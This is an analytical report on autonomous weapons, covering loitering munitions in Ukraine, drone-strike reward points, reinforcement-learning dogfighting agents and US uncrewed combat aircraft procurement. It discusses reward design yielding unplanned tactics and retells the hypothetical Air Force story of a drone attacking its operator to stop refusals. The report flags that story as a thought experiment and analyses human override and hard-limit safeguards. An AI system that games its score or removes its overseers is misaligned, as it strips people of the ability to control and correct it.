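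By 2026 the company was advertising something close to what it had denied. STM (2026) announced that 20 Kargus under one operator had flown to an exercise area in Turkey, detected and classified targets, and attacked them together, using live warheads. Güleryüz called this the "fully autonomous destruction of targets". STM also called them "designated targets", so people may have chosen them in advance. The announcement describes one exercise and is not evidence of what happened in 2020.

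The Kargu has a range of 10 km and can fly for a little over 30 minutes, so it can search far less ground than the Harpy. But its possible targets include people. Most places have far more people and vehicles than radars, and soldiers are hard to tell from civilians on camera.

### Finishing an attack when the link fails

In Ukraine, jamming has created demand for drones that can complete the last part of an attack on their own. CSIS reports that drones carry out roughly 80% of strike missions on both sides. Most depend on a continuous link to an operator, and if jamming or terrain cuts the link, most of them crash or drift off course. Each loss wastes considerable effort, because it can take three to six people to hit one target with a first-person-view drone, which a pilot flies by watching video from its camera.

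A drone pilot who loses the video feed a few seconds before impact has already done the hard part, finding the target and deciding to attack it. Software can then steer the drone to the target without deciding what to hit.

*How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) describes the Molniya, a cheap Russian fixed-wing drone that can continue its attack if the data link fails. The operator picks a target and locks on to it, and the software then follows that object in the camera picture and corrects the drone's course. The software cannot distinguish a tank from a tractor, because it only follows something that moves and stands out from its background.

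Of the four lost-link behaviours, the Molniya's is to finish an authorised engagement, so it would be semi-autonomous under the US directive. The operator's choice of target does limit what the drone attacks, but only as reliably as the software tracks that target. If the chosen lorry passes behind a bus, software that recognises neither vehicle could start following the bus.

A drone that finds its own target must do the operator's job of establishing whether there is anything to attack, what it is and whether it is on the list of permitted targets. A drone that only finishes an attack begun by an operator may miss or switch to something nearby, usually within seconds of a person's last look at the scene, whereas one that searches alone may travel tens of kilometres and attack something that no person on its side has seen.

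Public evidence on how well these functions work is mostly indirect. Bondar cites reports of about 2,200 launches of the Molniya-2 in September 2025, compared with roughly 400 of the Lancet, a more sophisticated Russian loitering munition that costs around $50,000. The first Molniyas cost about $300. Russian forces evidently think a cheap drone with simple guidance is worth using in large numbers. But launch counts don't measure how many drones hit their targets or how often the guidance was the reason.

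Footage can also mislead viewers about whether a person or software is steering a weapon. The Lancet's maker, ZALA Aero, says the Lancet hit a fast Ukrainian sea drone, and a Lancet operator described an AI feature that "takes over and does the job" in the final approach. But Ukrainian specialists told CSIS that the flight path in footage of the strike looked more like a human pilot's. Bondar adds that in the usual Lancet attack, a reconnaissance drone finds the target and people at a ground station select it.

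Most accounts of Ukraine's own drones also describe a person in charge of selecting targets. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found significant progress in partial autonomy but described fully autonomous warfare as an aspiration. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War, a US think tank, wrote that drones with machine learning still needed an operator for tasks such as identifying a target. More than a year later, the Ukrainian news report *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (UNN, 2026) concluded that AI helps drones and missiles navigate, recognize targets and correct course under jamming but cannot yet fully replace the operator.

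Some reports describe AI that does more than finish an attack. "Found it, hit it. Now without an operator" (title translated), a Radio Svoboda article by Kuzakov and Martyshchenko (2026), quotes someone who says the AI can spot a target a kilometre away that a person cannot see, and guide the drone to it. Such a system would notice the target before the pilot does, although the pilot may still decide whether to strike. Russian military channels have also claimed that Ukrainian drones guide themselves on to people by facial outline and body heat. Litnarovych, who reported the claim for the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media, noted that nobody had independently verified it.

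### Russia's V2U

Russia's V2U is the strongest candidate in the war in Ukraine for a drone that finds its own targets. Ukraine's military intelligence agency described it publicly in June 2025, when Russian forces were using it on the Sumy front. The agency said its key feature was the "ability to autonomously search for and select targets" (quoted in Hubina, 2025, *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*). Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) adds the caveat "if these reports are true". Much of the public evidence still comes from Ukraine, which has the wreckage but also has an interest in how the world sees Russian weapons.

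Bondar makes the most detailed case, concluding that Russia has "likely fielded a fully autonomous unmanned system in combat". The V2U drones that Ukrainian forces intercepted in June and July 2025 carried mobile-network modems, which an operator could have used to contact them. Those intercepted in October and November had no means of outside communication but did have a computer that could recognize objects.

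The missing modem is good evidence that nobody controlled these later drones in flight. It is weaker evidence that they chose their own targets, since a drone without a link can also fly to a location that planners picked before launch. The onboard computer makes it more plausible that the drones searched for targets themselves, but it is also used for navigation.

It is unclear whether the V2Us in the best-known incident chose their target autonomously. Bondar writes that in May 2025 seven V2Us reportedly left their planned mission after detecting a concentration of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked together. Bondar treats this as autonomous target selection and a group decision. But the incident happened before the drones without modems appeared. If the seven were like those intercepted in June and July, an operator could have redirected them. Calibre Defence also wrote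 that an operator could remotely guide the V2U to a target.

Sources disagree about what the V2U searches for. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s new V2U AI drone hunts Ukraine’s best weapons* describes software that compares camera footage with stored images of valuable equipment such as tanks, rocket launchers and air defences. Bondar lists vehicles, infrastructure and human activity. OECD's *Russian AI Drone V2U Autonomously Attacks Civilians in Ukraine* (2025), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, reports attacks on groups of people, including at markets. Calibre Defence thought it unclear what the drones had been trained to attack.

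If Euromaidan Press is right, the drone had a fairly narrow target list and the markets were hit by mistake. Under Bondar's wider description, a crowded market may have been close to what the software was programmed to find. Responsibility for the attacks depends greatly on which account is right, and film of them alone may not settle that.

The evidence that V2Us act as a swarm is even weaker. Observers describe six or seven flying in formation, scattering when air defences hit one of them, and regrouping. Bondar thinks they may recognize one another by sight, but says this inference cannot be confirmed.

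CSIS has been inconsistent about whether anyone has fielded full autonomy. In its later paper on defining autonomy, Bondar and Matt Mande write that "no one has fielded true end-to-end edge autonomy" and that Russia has come closest, but they also describe Russia as already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine.

The disagreement comes partly from using two standards of autonomy. The paper's standard is high: a drone must take a goal, plan its own route, navigate without satellites, identify the target and choose how to strike. Under the US directive, a drone is autonomous if it can select and engage a target without further help, even if it does so badly. The later V2Us probably meet the directive's definition, if the Ukrainian account of their software is correct, but there is much less evidence that they meet the paper's.

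### What earns points in Ukraine

A government can increase the use of self-guided drones without ordering it, by rewarding results and letting units choose their equipment. In late 2024 Ukraine launched Army of Drones Bonus, or ePoints, which awards units points for drone strikes they can prove on video, as Kabachynskyi explains for UNITED24 Media. Units spend the points on equipment in the online market of Brave1, a government technology agency. "The more you destroy, the more you receive," its head, Andrii Hrytseniuk, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

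In the first months of 2026, Ukrainian units used points to order equipment worth 14 billion hryvnias (roughly $300 million), and more than 181,000 items reached the front, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Over 181,000 drones, UGVs, EW systems, and other equipment were supplied* (2026).

| Result | Points reported |
|---|---|
| Killing a soldier | 6 at first, later 12 |
| Wounding a soldier | 8 |
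| Killing a drone operator | 25 |
| Capturing a soldier with a drone | 120 |
| Damaging or immobilising a tank | 20 |
| Destroying a tank | 40, or 8 in one account |
| Destroying a mobile rocket launcher | Up to 50 |

The Ukrainian cabinet agrees on the point values. *Ukrainian computer game-style drone attack system goes 'viral'*, a press article, gives the figures for drone operators and captures, and NDTV's *Ukraine's "Call Of Duty" Style War System Rewards Troops For Russian Kills* gives the figure for wounding. Kabachynskyi and the defence publisher Janes both give 40 points for a destroyed tank, but an opinion piece in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) gives 8. The two figures may come from different dates, since the values change with the government's priorities, or one may be wrong.

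It is not established whether units lose points for errors. The published values are all rewards, with no figure for hitting a civilian car, a decoy or a friendly vehicle. A strike that fails verification should at least earn nothing, and the unit has used up a drone. Unless the rules also deduct points, a unit that hits the wrong target scores about the same as one that misses, which encourages attacking when in doubt, although the law of war still applies.

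The points go to units and do not train any software, so they affect autonomy through what units buy. Suppose that guidance for the last few seconds turns three confirmed hits in ten launches into five. At 12 points a hit, the average return on a launch rises from 3.6 points to 6, and the unit can spend the extra points on more drones of the same kind. (The hit rates are invented.)

The scheme does much less to encourage drones like the later V2U. A unit needs video of the result, and a drone without a link cannot send any, so another drone has to film the strike. That is difficult if nobody knows where the first drone will attack. The largest reward in the table is for taking a prisoner, which requires someone to notice that a soldier is surrendering and not attack.

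Janes reports that the market sells pre-approved equipment, so the government can also decide which guidance functions units may buy there. According to the Ukrainian news agency UNN, the defence ministry has promised "significantly more points for new methods of using technologies". Self-guided attacks could qualify, though the new categories UNN lists are sniping, mobile fire groups and army aviation.

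McAuliffe (2026) worries in the opinion piece *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* that battlefield incentives will completely displace human targeting. This worry is well founded for the last seconds of an attack, where human control is already declining. Ukraine's incentives are mixed for target selection, because the need for proof favours strikes that people can watch.

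Russia, by contrast, paid for mass production of the Molniya, which volunteers had designed in garages, after it had proved itself in combat. The state did not have to write a requirement first, so it did not have to set a test of when the drone should stop. Bondar writes that Russia has continued to develop the V2U despite the civilian casualties it has caused. If the state decides whether to buy more of a drone based on its combat record, civilian deaths can affect that decision only if someone includes them in the record.

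### What bounds each weapon

| Weapon | Target | Search area and time | What people decide beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | Radar signals in its library | A preset area, up to nine hours | The area and the library |
| Kargu-2 | People or vehicles; whether an operator must confirm them is disputed | Range of 10 km, a little over 30 minutes | At least where to send it |
| Molniya | One object that an operator has locked on to | No search; the end of one flight | The target |
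| V2U | Disputed | Range of 40–60 km, or over 100 km with a petrol engine | A planned mission, which it may leave |

Each of these weapons has limited fuel or battery power and cannot go on to another target after a successful attack, which rules out open-ended optimization in its fullest form. Limited fuel or power restricts how long the weapon can search but does not affect what it mistakes for a target. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross observed that armed forces mostly used autonomous weapons against certain military objects, for limited periods, in restricted areas without civilians and under close supervision. Harpy can fit most of that description if its users choose the area well, but it is not closely supervised. According to the Ukrainian account, only the time limit applies to the V2U.

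Public evidence does not show more than narrow goal-directedness in any of these weapons. The Molniya steers towards one object, and the Harpy can wait and try again. STM describes Kargu-2 drones that divide targets among themselves and continue if some of the drones are lost. But an exercise with designated targets is a weak test of whether the drones would find another way to achieve a goal after their first approach failed.

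The V2U's goal-directedness is the hardest to judge. Fairly simple rules could make the drones leave a planned mission or regroup after a loss, although both behaviours seem like pursuing a goal by new means. A drone might turn towards whatever most resembles a target, stay close to its neighbours and scatter when one disappears. Bondar compares the formations to flocks of migrating birds, which need no shared plan either.

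If the May 2025 report is accurate and no operator intervened, the seven drones abandoned their mission for something else that came into view, rather than finding another way to complete it. An observer would have predicted their behaviour better by assuming that they attacked clusters of vehicles and people than by assuming that they were pursuing the mission. The V2U would then be dangerous mainly because its target class is too broad and nobody can call it back. It can attack a market without being very good at pursuing goals.

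## Air-combat agents trained by reward

Software agents that fly fighter aircraft in mock combat are nearly the opposite of the V2U. They pursue a goal very skilfully, but their task is narrow. Developers train many of them by reinforcement learning, in which the software learns through repeated trial and error which actions raise a numerical score.

The training score acts as the requirement, because nobody writes out the manoeuvres and developers steer the software mostly by choosing what earns or loses points. It is cruder than a procurement document. A contractor who reads that a drone must disable radars knows without being told that it should not collide with an airliner on the way. If developers leave that out of the score, training will teach it only by luck. A score also seldom has a pass mark, so training resembles a contest that ranks bidders.

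### The AlphaDogfight Trials

In August 2020 DARPA held the final of the AlphaDogfight Trials, in which agents from eight teams flew simulated F-16s in one-on-one dogfights. DeMay, White and colleagues (2022) describe in *AlphaDogfight Trials* how their laboratory at Johns Hopkins University built the simulator and ran the contest.

The aircraft had no simulated bullets. An agent did damage by keeping its opponent within one degree of its own nose, at a distance of 500 to 3,000 feet. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, who built Lockheed Martin's entry, give the formula:

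damage per second = (3,000 − distance in feet) / 2,500

A second on target at a range of 1,000 feet therefore did four times as much damage as a second at 2,500 feet. An aircraft lost if its health fell to zero or it dropped below an altitude of 1,000 feet, and a fight that lasted five minutes was a draw.

The agents received the exact position, speed and attitude of both aircraft, without the errors of a real sensor. The human pilot had to read similar information from a virtual-reality headset while flying.

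Heron Systems, a small American company, won the AlphaDogfight Trials with an agent called Falco. According to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020) and DeMay and colleagues, Falco beat Lockheed's agent 16–4 in the final, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot, call sign Banger, 5–0. Banger never fired a shot. Lockheed's agent also beat a graduate of the Air Force's weapons instructor course 5–0, so the machines' advantage did not depend on Heron's methods alone.

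Perfect information probably accounts for much of that advantage, since real pilots and sensors lose track of opponents. Other conditions favoured the pilot, who felt none of the acceleration of a real dogfight and could learn from one round to the next, while the rules barred the agents from learning during the event. Colonel Dan Javorsek, who managed the programme, warned that the agents might have been "latching onto some weird digital artifact" of the simulator (The Next Web's *An AI just embarrassed the US Air Force in a virtual dogfight* (2020)).

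### Falco's head-on attack

Falco tended to turn straight towards its opponent and shoot as the two aircraft closed on each other. Heron had not programmed it to do this. Brett Darcey, the company's vice president, explained in Overt Defense's *Exclusive Interview* (2020) that the reward was simple, based on the angle and distance to the target and some other terms built from those two.

The agents trained against one another in a league, and Falco built up the equivalent of 31 years of flying. Darcey thinks the agents first became good at conventional manoeuvres, in which each tries to get behind the other, and then defended so well that many fights ended in draws. Agents that attacked head-on started winning, and Heron kept the winners.

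This fits the definition of goal-directedness well, because the agents found a new way to score highly when the old one was blocked. They found it in training, but Falco could also change its approach in flight. When an opponent avoided meeting it head-on, Falco could still get behind and shoot. Its task was still narrow, with one opponent, five minutes and the basic flight controls, and it did not choose its target or decide whether to fight.

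The U.S. Air Force's *AFMAN11-214* (2022) generally requires aircraft in mock combat to stay at least 500 feet apart. Within 9,000 feet, a pilot must also stop any gun attack from more than 135 degrees off the target's tail, which rules out head-on gun attacks. The 2020 simulator enforced neither limit, and Javorsek told Aviation Week's *DARPA* that both aircraft "were violating routinely". Some of Falco's passes came within 100 feet of a collision, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations*.

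Nobody had given Falco these rules, so it was not disobeying them. Nor was the behaviour clearly a fault. The limits exist to protect people in training and do not apply in war, and Banger said he would love an autonomous aircraft to take that shot at an enemy. Even in combat, though, a pilot who destroys an aircraft at very close range may fly into the debris. A near-collision may be an acceptable risk for a cheap uncrewed aircraft fighting alone, but it is a much worse one beside a human wingman, who would not expect it. Darcey acknowledged that Falco would work poorly with such a partner and had no way of accepting human input.

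### What one term in the score can do

Lockheed's agent shows the effect of reward design more exactly because Pope and colleagues published its reward equations. They trained three policies separately, and a fourth program switched between them during a fight. One policy, called Control Zone, manoeuvred for the position behind an opponent that the opponent cannot escape. The other two were "shooters", which differed mainly in how strongly they favoured close-range shots.

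The Control Zone score included this term for position:

(θ − 2) × S − θ + 1

θ runs from 0, when the agent's nose points at the opponent, to 1, when it points directly away. S is close to 0 when the agent is behind the opponent and close to 1 when it is in front. For the shooters, the researchers replaced the whole term with −θ^(4/9), which does not depend on whether the agent is in front of or behind the opponent.

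| Position | Control Zone term | Shooter term |
|---|---|---|
| Behind the opponent, pointing at it | +1 | 0 |
| Head-on, each pointing at the other | −1 | 0 |
| Opponent behind, pointing at the agent | −1 | −1 |

The shooter term's best value is zero, so a head-on approach scores as well on it as an approach from behind. The shooters learned to attack from every side, although other parts of their score still penalized them for being in the opponent's sights. A reviewer who saw only the stated objective, to win dogfights, would have found no difference between the behaviours.

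Some of the team's choices had unintended effects. To give the shooters more firing practice, the researchers made the aircraft ten times harder to destroy in training. They suspect that this is why the finished agent tended to break off inside 800 feet and manoeuvre for a better position, while Falco kept shooting. They had also left the opponent's health out of both the agent's information and its reward, so the agent sometimes let a nearly beaten opponent recover the advantage. DeMay and colleagues warn more generally that extra rewards for seemingly good behaviour, though they speed up learning, often encourage behaviour outside the spirit of the game.

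### From the simulator to the X-62A

DARPA next moved to a real aircraft, the X-62A VISTA, a modified two-seat F-16 at the Air Force Test Pilot School in California. Agents first flew it in December 2022 (DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight*, 2023). By September 2023, the project had made 21 test flights and its engineers had changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software (DefenseScoop, 2024). They reprogrammed the agents almost daily (The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air*).

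According to The Air Current, the X-62A has "safety trips", a system separate from the agents and proven in the late 1990s, which monitors more than 200 limits to keep the aircraft safe. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory credits this design with letting the team update an agent and fly it again within hours. The team could test software it did not yet trust because the safety system could override it.

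Engineers can turn a training rule into either a penalty or a constraint. For the 500-foot rule, they could subtract points in training whenever two aircraft come too close, as Lockheed's team did for low flying. Or they could program a separate monitor to intervene at that distance, whatever the agent is doing. Combat norms such as firing only at a confirmed enemy are harder to convert, because they depend on identifying the aircraft. Later work on the X-62A included rules to keep autonomous aircraft within operational limits that users set, according to the Air Force Test Center's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with mission systems upgrades*. Such limits are closer to the US directive's limits on area and time than a minimum altitude is.

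In September 2023 the X-62A flew against a human-piloted F-16. The agents began with defensive manoeuvres and then flew nose-to-nose passes, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could switch off the AI but did not need to during the dogfights, according to The European's *US Air Force Reveals First AI vs Human Dogfight*.

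The Air Force did not say who won, so these flights are evidence that the agents flew safely, not that they fought better than the human pilot. The closest reported distance was four times the minimum in the training rules. If the team also followed the rule on gun attacks, the agents could not have used the move that won AlphaDogfight. The tests therefore support only the conclusion that a learned agent can manoeuvre hard against a crewed fighter within limits that other software enforces.

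### Tests in 2025 and 2026

Helsing, a European defence company, has tested an agent called Centaur in a Gripen E, a fighter made by Sweden's Saab. Osborne reports in *Helsing And Saab-Developed Artificial Intelligence Flies Gripen* that Centaur was trained by reinforcement learning. It made three flights between 28 May and 3 June 2025, and on the third it faced a crewed Gripen D in simulated combat beyond visual range, where pilots fire missiles at opponents they cannot see. The Gripen's own sensors supplied the targeting data, according to The War Zone's *Saab's Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements*, so Centaur lacked the perfect information that the AlphaDogfight agents had.

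A pilot was aboard throughout and could take control. Accounts differ on the pilot's role in firing the simulated missiles. Saab (2025) announced that Centaur "cued the pilot to fire", while Defence Industry Europe's *Helsing’s AI agent Centaur successfully tested on Saab Gripen E fighter* says it issued "fire commands", which may not have left the decision to the pilot. Saab's wording is more specific, and The War Zone also describes firing cues to the pilot, so Centaur probably flew the aircraft into position and recommended the shot, and the pilot decided whether to fire.

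In February 2026 Lockheed Martin announced that it had tested a missile-evasion agent on the X-62A. Students at the Test Pilot School flew more than 100 test points, and engineers corrected the code and reloaded it within hours, according to The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026). Lockheed said the tests demonstrated "robust" transfer from simulation to reality, though the corrections suggest that the transfer was imperfect.

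An agent that only dodges missiles selects no targets, so it would not make an aircraft an autonomous weapon under the US directive. But if it were rewarded only for survival, its best response to any warning might be to fly home, so developers would need to add a reward for returning to the mission. The size of that reward would determine how much danger the aircraft accepted.

### The drone that attacked its operator

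The best-known story about a military score going wrong describes a simulated test that never took place. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. Robinson and Bridgewater, in *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*, reported that he had described a test of a drone ordered to find and destroy missile sites, with a human operator making the final decision on each attack. In his account, training had taught the drone that destroying the sites was preferred, so it treated the operator's refusals as an obstacle and attacked the operator.

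The society later added a correction, which Daily Kos' *AI Drone Operator Frags Its Commanding Officer* reproduces. Hamilton said that the story was a hypothetical "thought experiment" from outside the military, and that the Air Force had not tested any weaponized AI in this way, real or simulated. He added that nobody would need to run the experiment to see that the outcome was plausible.

The story does illustrate a real design error. If a drone earns points for every site it destroys but must skip a site when the operator refuses, its score rises when nobody can refuse. Subtracting points for attacking the operator would not fully solve this, because destroying the radio might prevent refusals just as well. A better design would award points only for attacks the operator has approved, since a drone without an operator could then score nothing. But if training also shapes the drone's reports,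 the drone would still have an incentive to win approval by making a doubtful site look certain.

The story is still not evidence, because nobody trained the drone and there was no behaviour to observe. To get the outcome it describes, a simulation's designers would also have to let the drone attack its operator and treat silence as permission. Falco could not have done this, because its simulated world contained no operator and it controlled only the ailerons, elevator, rudder and throttle. Heron's head-on attacks are better evidence that a simple score can produce tactics nobody planned.

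### Penalties, hard limits and pilots

Developers can keep an agent within bounds by writing a rule into its reward, enforcing a limit outside the learned software, or letting a pilot take over.

| Safeguard | What it can cover | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Rule in the score | Anything the simulator can measure | The gain outweighs the penalty, or the real conditions differ from training |
| Hard limit outside the learned software | Anything instruments can measure in flight | An instrument is wrong, or someone sets the limit badly |
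| Pilot who can take over | Anything the pilot notices and understands | There is too little time, or the display misleads |

An agent may still break a rule that is enforced only by a penalty in its score. Lockheed's agents lost up to four points at every step for flying too low, and the penalty began well above the 1,000-foot floor. Pope and colleagues tested 12 versions that had this penalty at both levels of the software, and these lost 27 of 3,600 fights by dropping below the floor. That is a good record in a game, but in real aircraft it would mean a crash about every 133 fights. The version they entered in the final had no such losses in 300 fights, which is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 1%.

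The advantage of penalties over hard limits is that the agent learns to plan around them. Heron's early agents hit the floor almost half the time when they were defending, so the company made avoiding it a priority. In the last fight, Banger dived towards the floor, and Falco followed without crossing it. An agent that had never encountered the floor in training might keep flying at it, and a separate monitor would have to interrupt its manoeuvres each time. The sensible course is to use a penalty to teach the agent the limit and a monitor to enforce it.

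A pilot who can switch off the AI is most useful when something happens that nobody foresaw, such as an airliner straying into the fight. But if the X-62A's nose-to-nose passes had a closing speed of 1,200 miles per hour, the two aircraft would have closed the last 2,000 feet between them in little more than a second. Patriot crews had about a minute and still fired on a friendly aircraft. The X-62A's pilots never had to switch off the AI during the dogfights, so those flights did not test whether they could have done it in time.

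The safeguards also differ in how easily they can lapse in wartime. Banger said that training rules build habits, which left him reluctant to take the head-on shots that Falco exploited. A penalty in the score gives an agent something like a habit, which lasts until developers retrain it. A hard limit may disappear with a change of settings, and commanders who want more aggressive flying will have a reason to make that change. A person on the ground can take over only through a working link, so an uncrewed fighter such as the Collaborative Combat Aircraft that the US Air Force is buying would have to rely on its training and hard limits whenever that link failed.

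## US purchases of uncrewed combat aircraft and drone swarms

The Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) is an uncrewed jet that the US Air Force wants to fly alongside its crewed fighters. The Air Force ordered two versions into production in June 2026, while the Pentagon was buying small attack drones by the tens of thousands. The Air Force has firmly stated publicly that only a person may decide to fire a CCA's weapons. The published terms for the small drones mostly describe the criteria for winning a contest.

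### From Replicator to a new command

In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, announced Replicator, an initiative to field thousands of autonomous vehicles within two years. Hicks wanted machines that were "small, smart, cheap, and many". Bajak reported in *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (2023) that the initiative's funding was uncertain and its details vague. The clearest public measure of its success was therefore how many machines arrived and when.

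The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, set up in late 2025, replaced Replicator. According to CSIS, it started with $225 million, and the Pentagon then requested roughly $54 billion for its fiscal 2027 budget, about 240 times as much. By early July 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had also ordered the creation of a single portfolio manager for unmanned systems (Williams, *Under new management*, 2026).

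On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, with "service-like authorities" to speed up the adoption of autonomous and robotic systems. He said it would "fuse procurement with operations at scale" (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Each armed service will also set up its own component of the command (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

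A new command of this kind needs legislation. A temporary team called Project Agincourt is preparing for the command, which is due to reach initial operational capability on 1 October 2027, according to a memorandum of 30 November that Vincent obtained. The team has until the end of December to discuss the proposed powers with Congress and until 7 January to nominate a commander. If Congress does not act, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has, according to the memorandum.

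The memorandum also gives the command's approved mission, which is to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and to provide lasting combat power "while winning the cost exchange". The cost exchange is the comparison of what an attack costs each side.

These aims provide very little restraint by themselves. Under S2MARTS's *Drone Dominance Program* (2026), a Pentagon request to industry for small attack drones, a long-range drone and its munition cost $7,750 together. If winning the cost exchange were the only aim, sending one at something that might be a $1 million enemy vehicle would pay on average whenever

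*p* × $1,000,000 > $7,750

where *p* is the probability that the target is what it seems. That is true of any probability above about 0.8%. The law of war would not allow an attack on such odds, and no official would write that rule on purpose. But everything that raises the threshold, such as the harm from hitting a civilian lorry, has to come from somewhere other than the mission.

Mission statements are general and wouldn't be expected to include a timer or a target list, so the limits on the command's weapons will depend on the requirements that officials later write for each one. Combining buyers and users could help, because a unit that finds its drones attacking the wrong vehicles could get the requirement changed within weeks. But the people writing the limits will also work for an organization whose mission is speed, scale and low cost. This makes the senior review of autonomous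 weapons more important, because it comes from outside the command.

### Who fires a CCA's missile

The two aircraft are General Atomics' FQ-42A and Anduril's FQ-44A, also called Fury. (The prototypes have a Y in front of their names.) On 17 June 2026 the Air Force awarded both companies production contracts for at least 150 aircraft in total by the end of the decade, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*. By September the Air Force was planning for at least 500 by 2032, as Trevithick reported in *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032* (2026), and it eventually wants about 1,000.

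Production is at an early stage. The first Fury built in Ohio had left the production line by the end of July (Ryan (2026), *Air Force CCA Aircraft Move Into Early Production*). In October General Atomics brought in another manufacturer, Spirit Defense, to help meet rising demand (Trevithick (2026), *General Atomics FQ-42 CCA Drone Production Ramp Up To Be Boosted*).

In July a YFQ-44A fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile at a simulated target over the Mojave Desert. The Air Force wrote in *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* that "CCA will not autonomously employ weapons" and that only a human operator may decide to release one. In the same announcement, General Dale White said the tests confirmed that the aircraft could "execute the weapon employment sequence autonomously within pilot-defined parameters".

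The two statements are compatible if a person chooses the target and authorizes the attack, and the aircraft handles the remaining steps. UK Defence Journal interpreted the arrangement roughly this way. It also fits Anduril's account of the test, quoted in Trevithick (2026), *YFQ-44A Fury ‘Fighter Drone’ Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile*. In that account, Anduril's software received the target's track, an operator ordered the aircraft to engage that target, and the aircraft fired. On this evidence, the CCA would be semi-autonomous under the US directive.

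But "pilot-defined parameters" could cover much more. A pilot might mark a block of sky and tell the CCA to shoot any hostile aircraft in it for the next ten minutes. The pilot would have defined the parameters, but the CCA would select the targets, which would make it an autonomous weapon. The Air Force's flat statement about weapons rules this out for now.

That statement is stricter than Pentagon policy, which would let a CCA choose its own targets if it passed senior review. But the statement appears in a press release, which doesn't bind the Air Force as a contract or a law would. The software might also need only modest changes to work without the operator's approval, since the aircraft already carries out the rest of the sequence.

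The Air Force also wrote that the operator keeps command and control of the aircraft "at all times". No one can guarantee that in the heavily defended airspace where the aircraft is meant to fly. A pilot flying a few miles away may be able to keep a link that a distant ground station would lose, but an enemy can still jam it or shoot the pilot down. If the rule on weapons holds, a CCA that is out of contact cannot start an attack. The announcement doesn't specify what it would do instead, though its usefulness would depend largely on whether it flew home, stayed with the formation, or kept manoeuvring to draw fire.

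The July shot is good evidence that the aircraft carries out an order to fire, but weak evidence that it would hold fire when it should, because published accounts mention a single simulated target and no friendly or civilian aircraft to tell apart from it. In a more informative test, the operator would cancel the attack just before launch, then repeat the test with the link cut after the order to engage. The other design, the YFQ-42, has since reached the same stage by launching an AIM-120 from its internal bay (Singsit (2026), in *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay*).

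### Buying the software separately

The US Air Force can buy the mission autonomy software for a Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) from a different company than the one that builds the aircraft, an approach it calls "software sold separately". Mission autonomy software plans and carries out the mission, while other software keeps the aircraft flying. *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* names six companies from which the Air Force can buy mission autonomy licences over six years: Anduril, General Atomics, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, RTX's Collins Aerospace and Shield AI.

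Anduril, Collins and Shield AI also won six-month contracts to develop their software as far as they could. The Air Force will then keep one or two of the companies for another six months, and it plans to choose a main supplier by summer 2027.

The Autonomy Government Reference Architecture, which the government owns, makes this competition possible by setting common rules for connecting software to aircraft. In February 2026 the Air Force announced that it had used the architecture to run Collins's software on the YFQ-42 and Shield AI's on the YFQ-44 (Defense One, *Flight tests validate mix-and-match approach to robot-wingman autonomy*, 2026). Software companies get a development kit for writing specific behaviours, and the aircraft makers integrate the result with the flight software (Mobility Engineering Technology, *Air Force Validates Software Architecture for Collaborative Combat Aircraft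 Program*).

An arrangement like this could make limits easier to enforce. Every order to fire has to pass from the mission software to the aircraft, so the government could put a small program of its own between them. Before passing on the order, that program would check that the aircraft was inside its permitted area, that the time limit had not expired and that an operator had approved this particular target. The same program would work with all six companies' products, so engineers could test it thoroughly once and keep it unchanged when the mission software changed. The X-62A test aircraft already had something similar for flight safety.

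Government ownership would also let officials tighten a limit without waiting for a supplier to agree, and replace a company whose software kept ordering attacks that the checking program had to block. With a single supplier, they might have to put up with the problem or ground the fleet.

This is a good argument for what the architecture could do, but the Air Force has presented it as a way to swap and update software, and its announcements do not mention such a checking program. The program would also be better at enforcing limits on time and area than at checking targets, because it would probably have to identify targets using the same sensors and labels as the mission software. If that software had mistaken an airliner for a bomber, the program would treat the attack as an approved attack on a bomber and allow it.

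Modularity also creates more combinations to test. Six companies' software on two aircraft makes 12 pairings, and each update to the software or the aircraft creates more. Software that breaks off an attack safely in one aircraft may do so too late in another that turns more slowly. Quick updates are often useful. After a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off in April, the type returned to flight about six weeks later with a software fix. But updates can also introduce behaviour that nobody has tested with the rest of the aircraft. If a CCA were approved as an autonomous weapon, it is unclear whether switching its mission software supplier would be a big enough change to require another senior review.

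The payment terms may influence the software as much as the architecture does. The Air Force will pay the full licence fee only if a company provides what operators need, and it will base the amount on the operators' feedback and on performance in combat.

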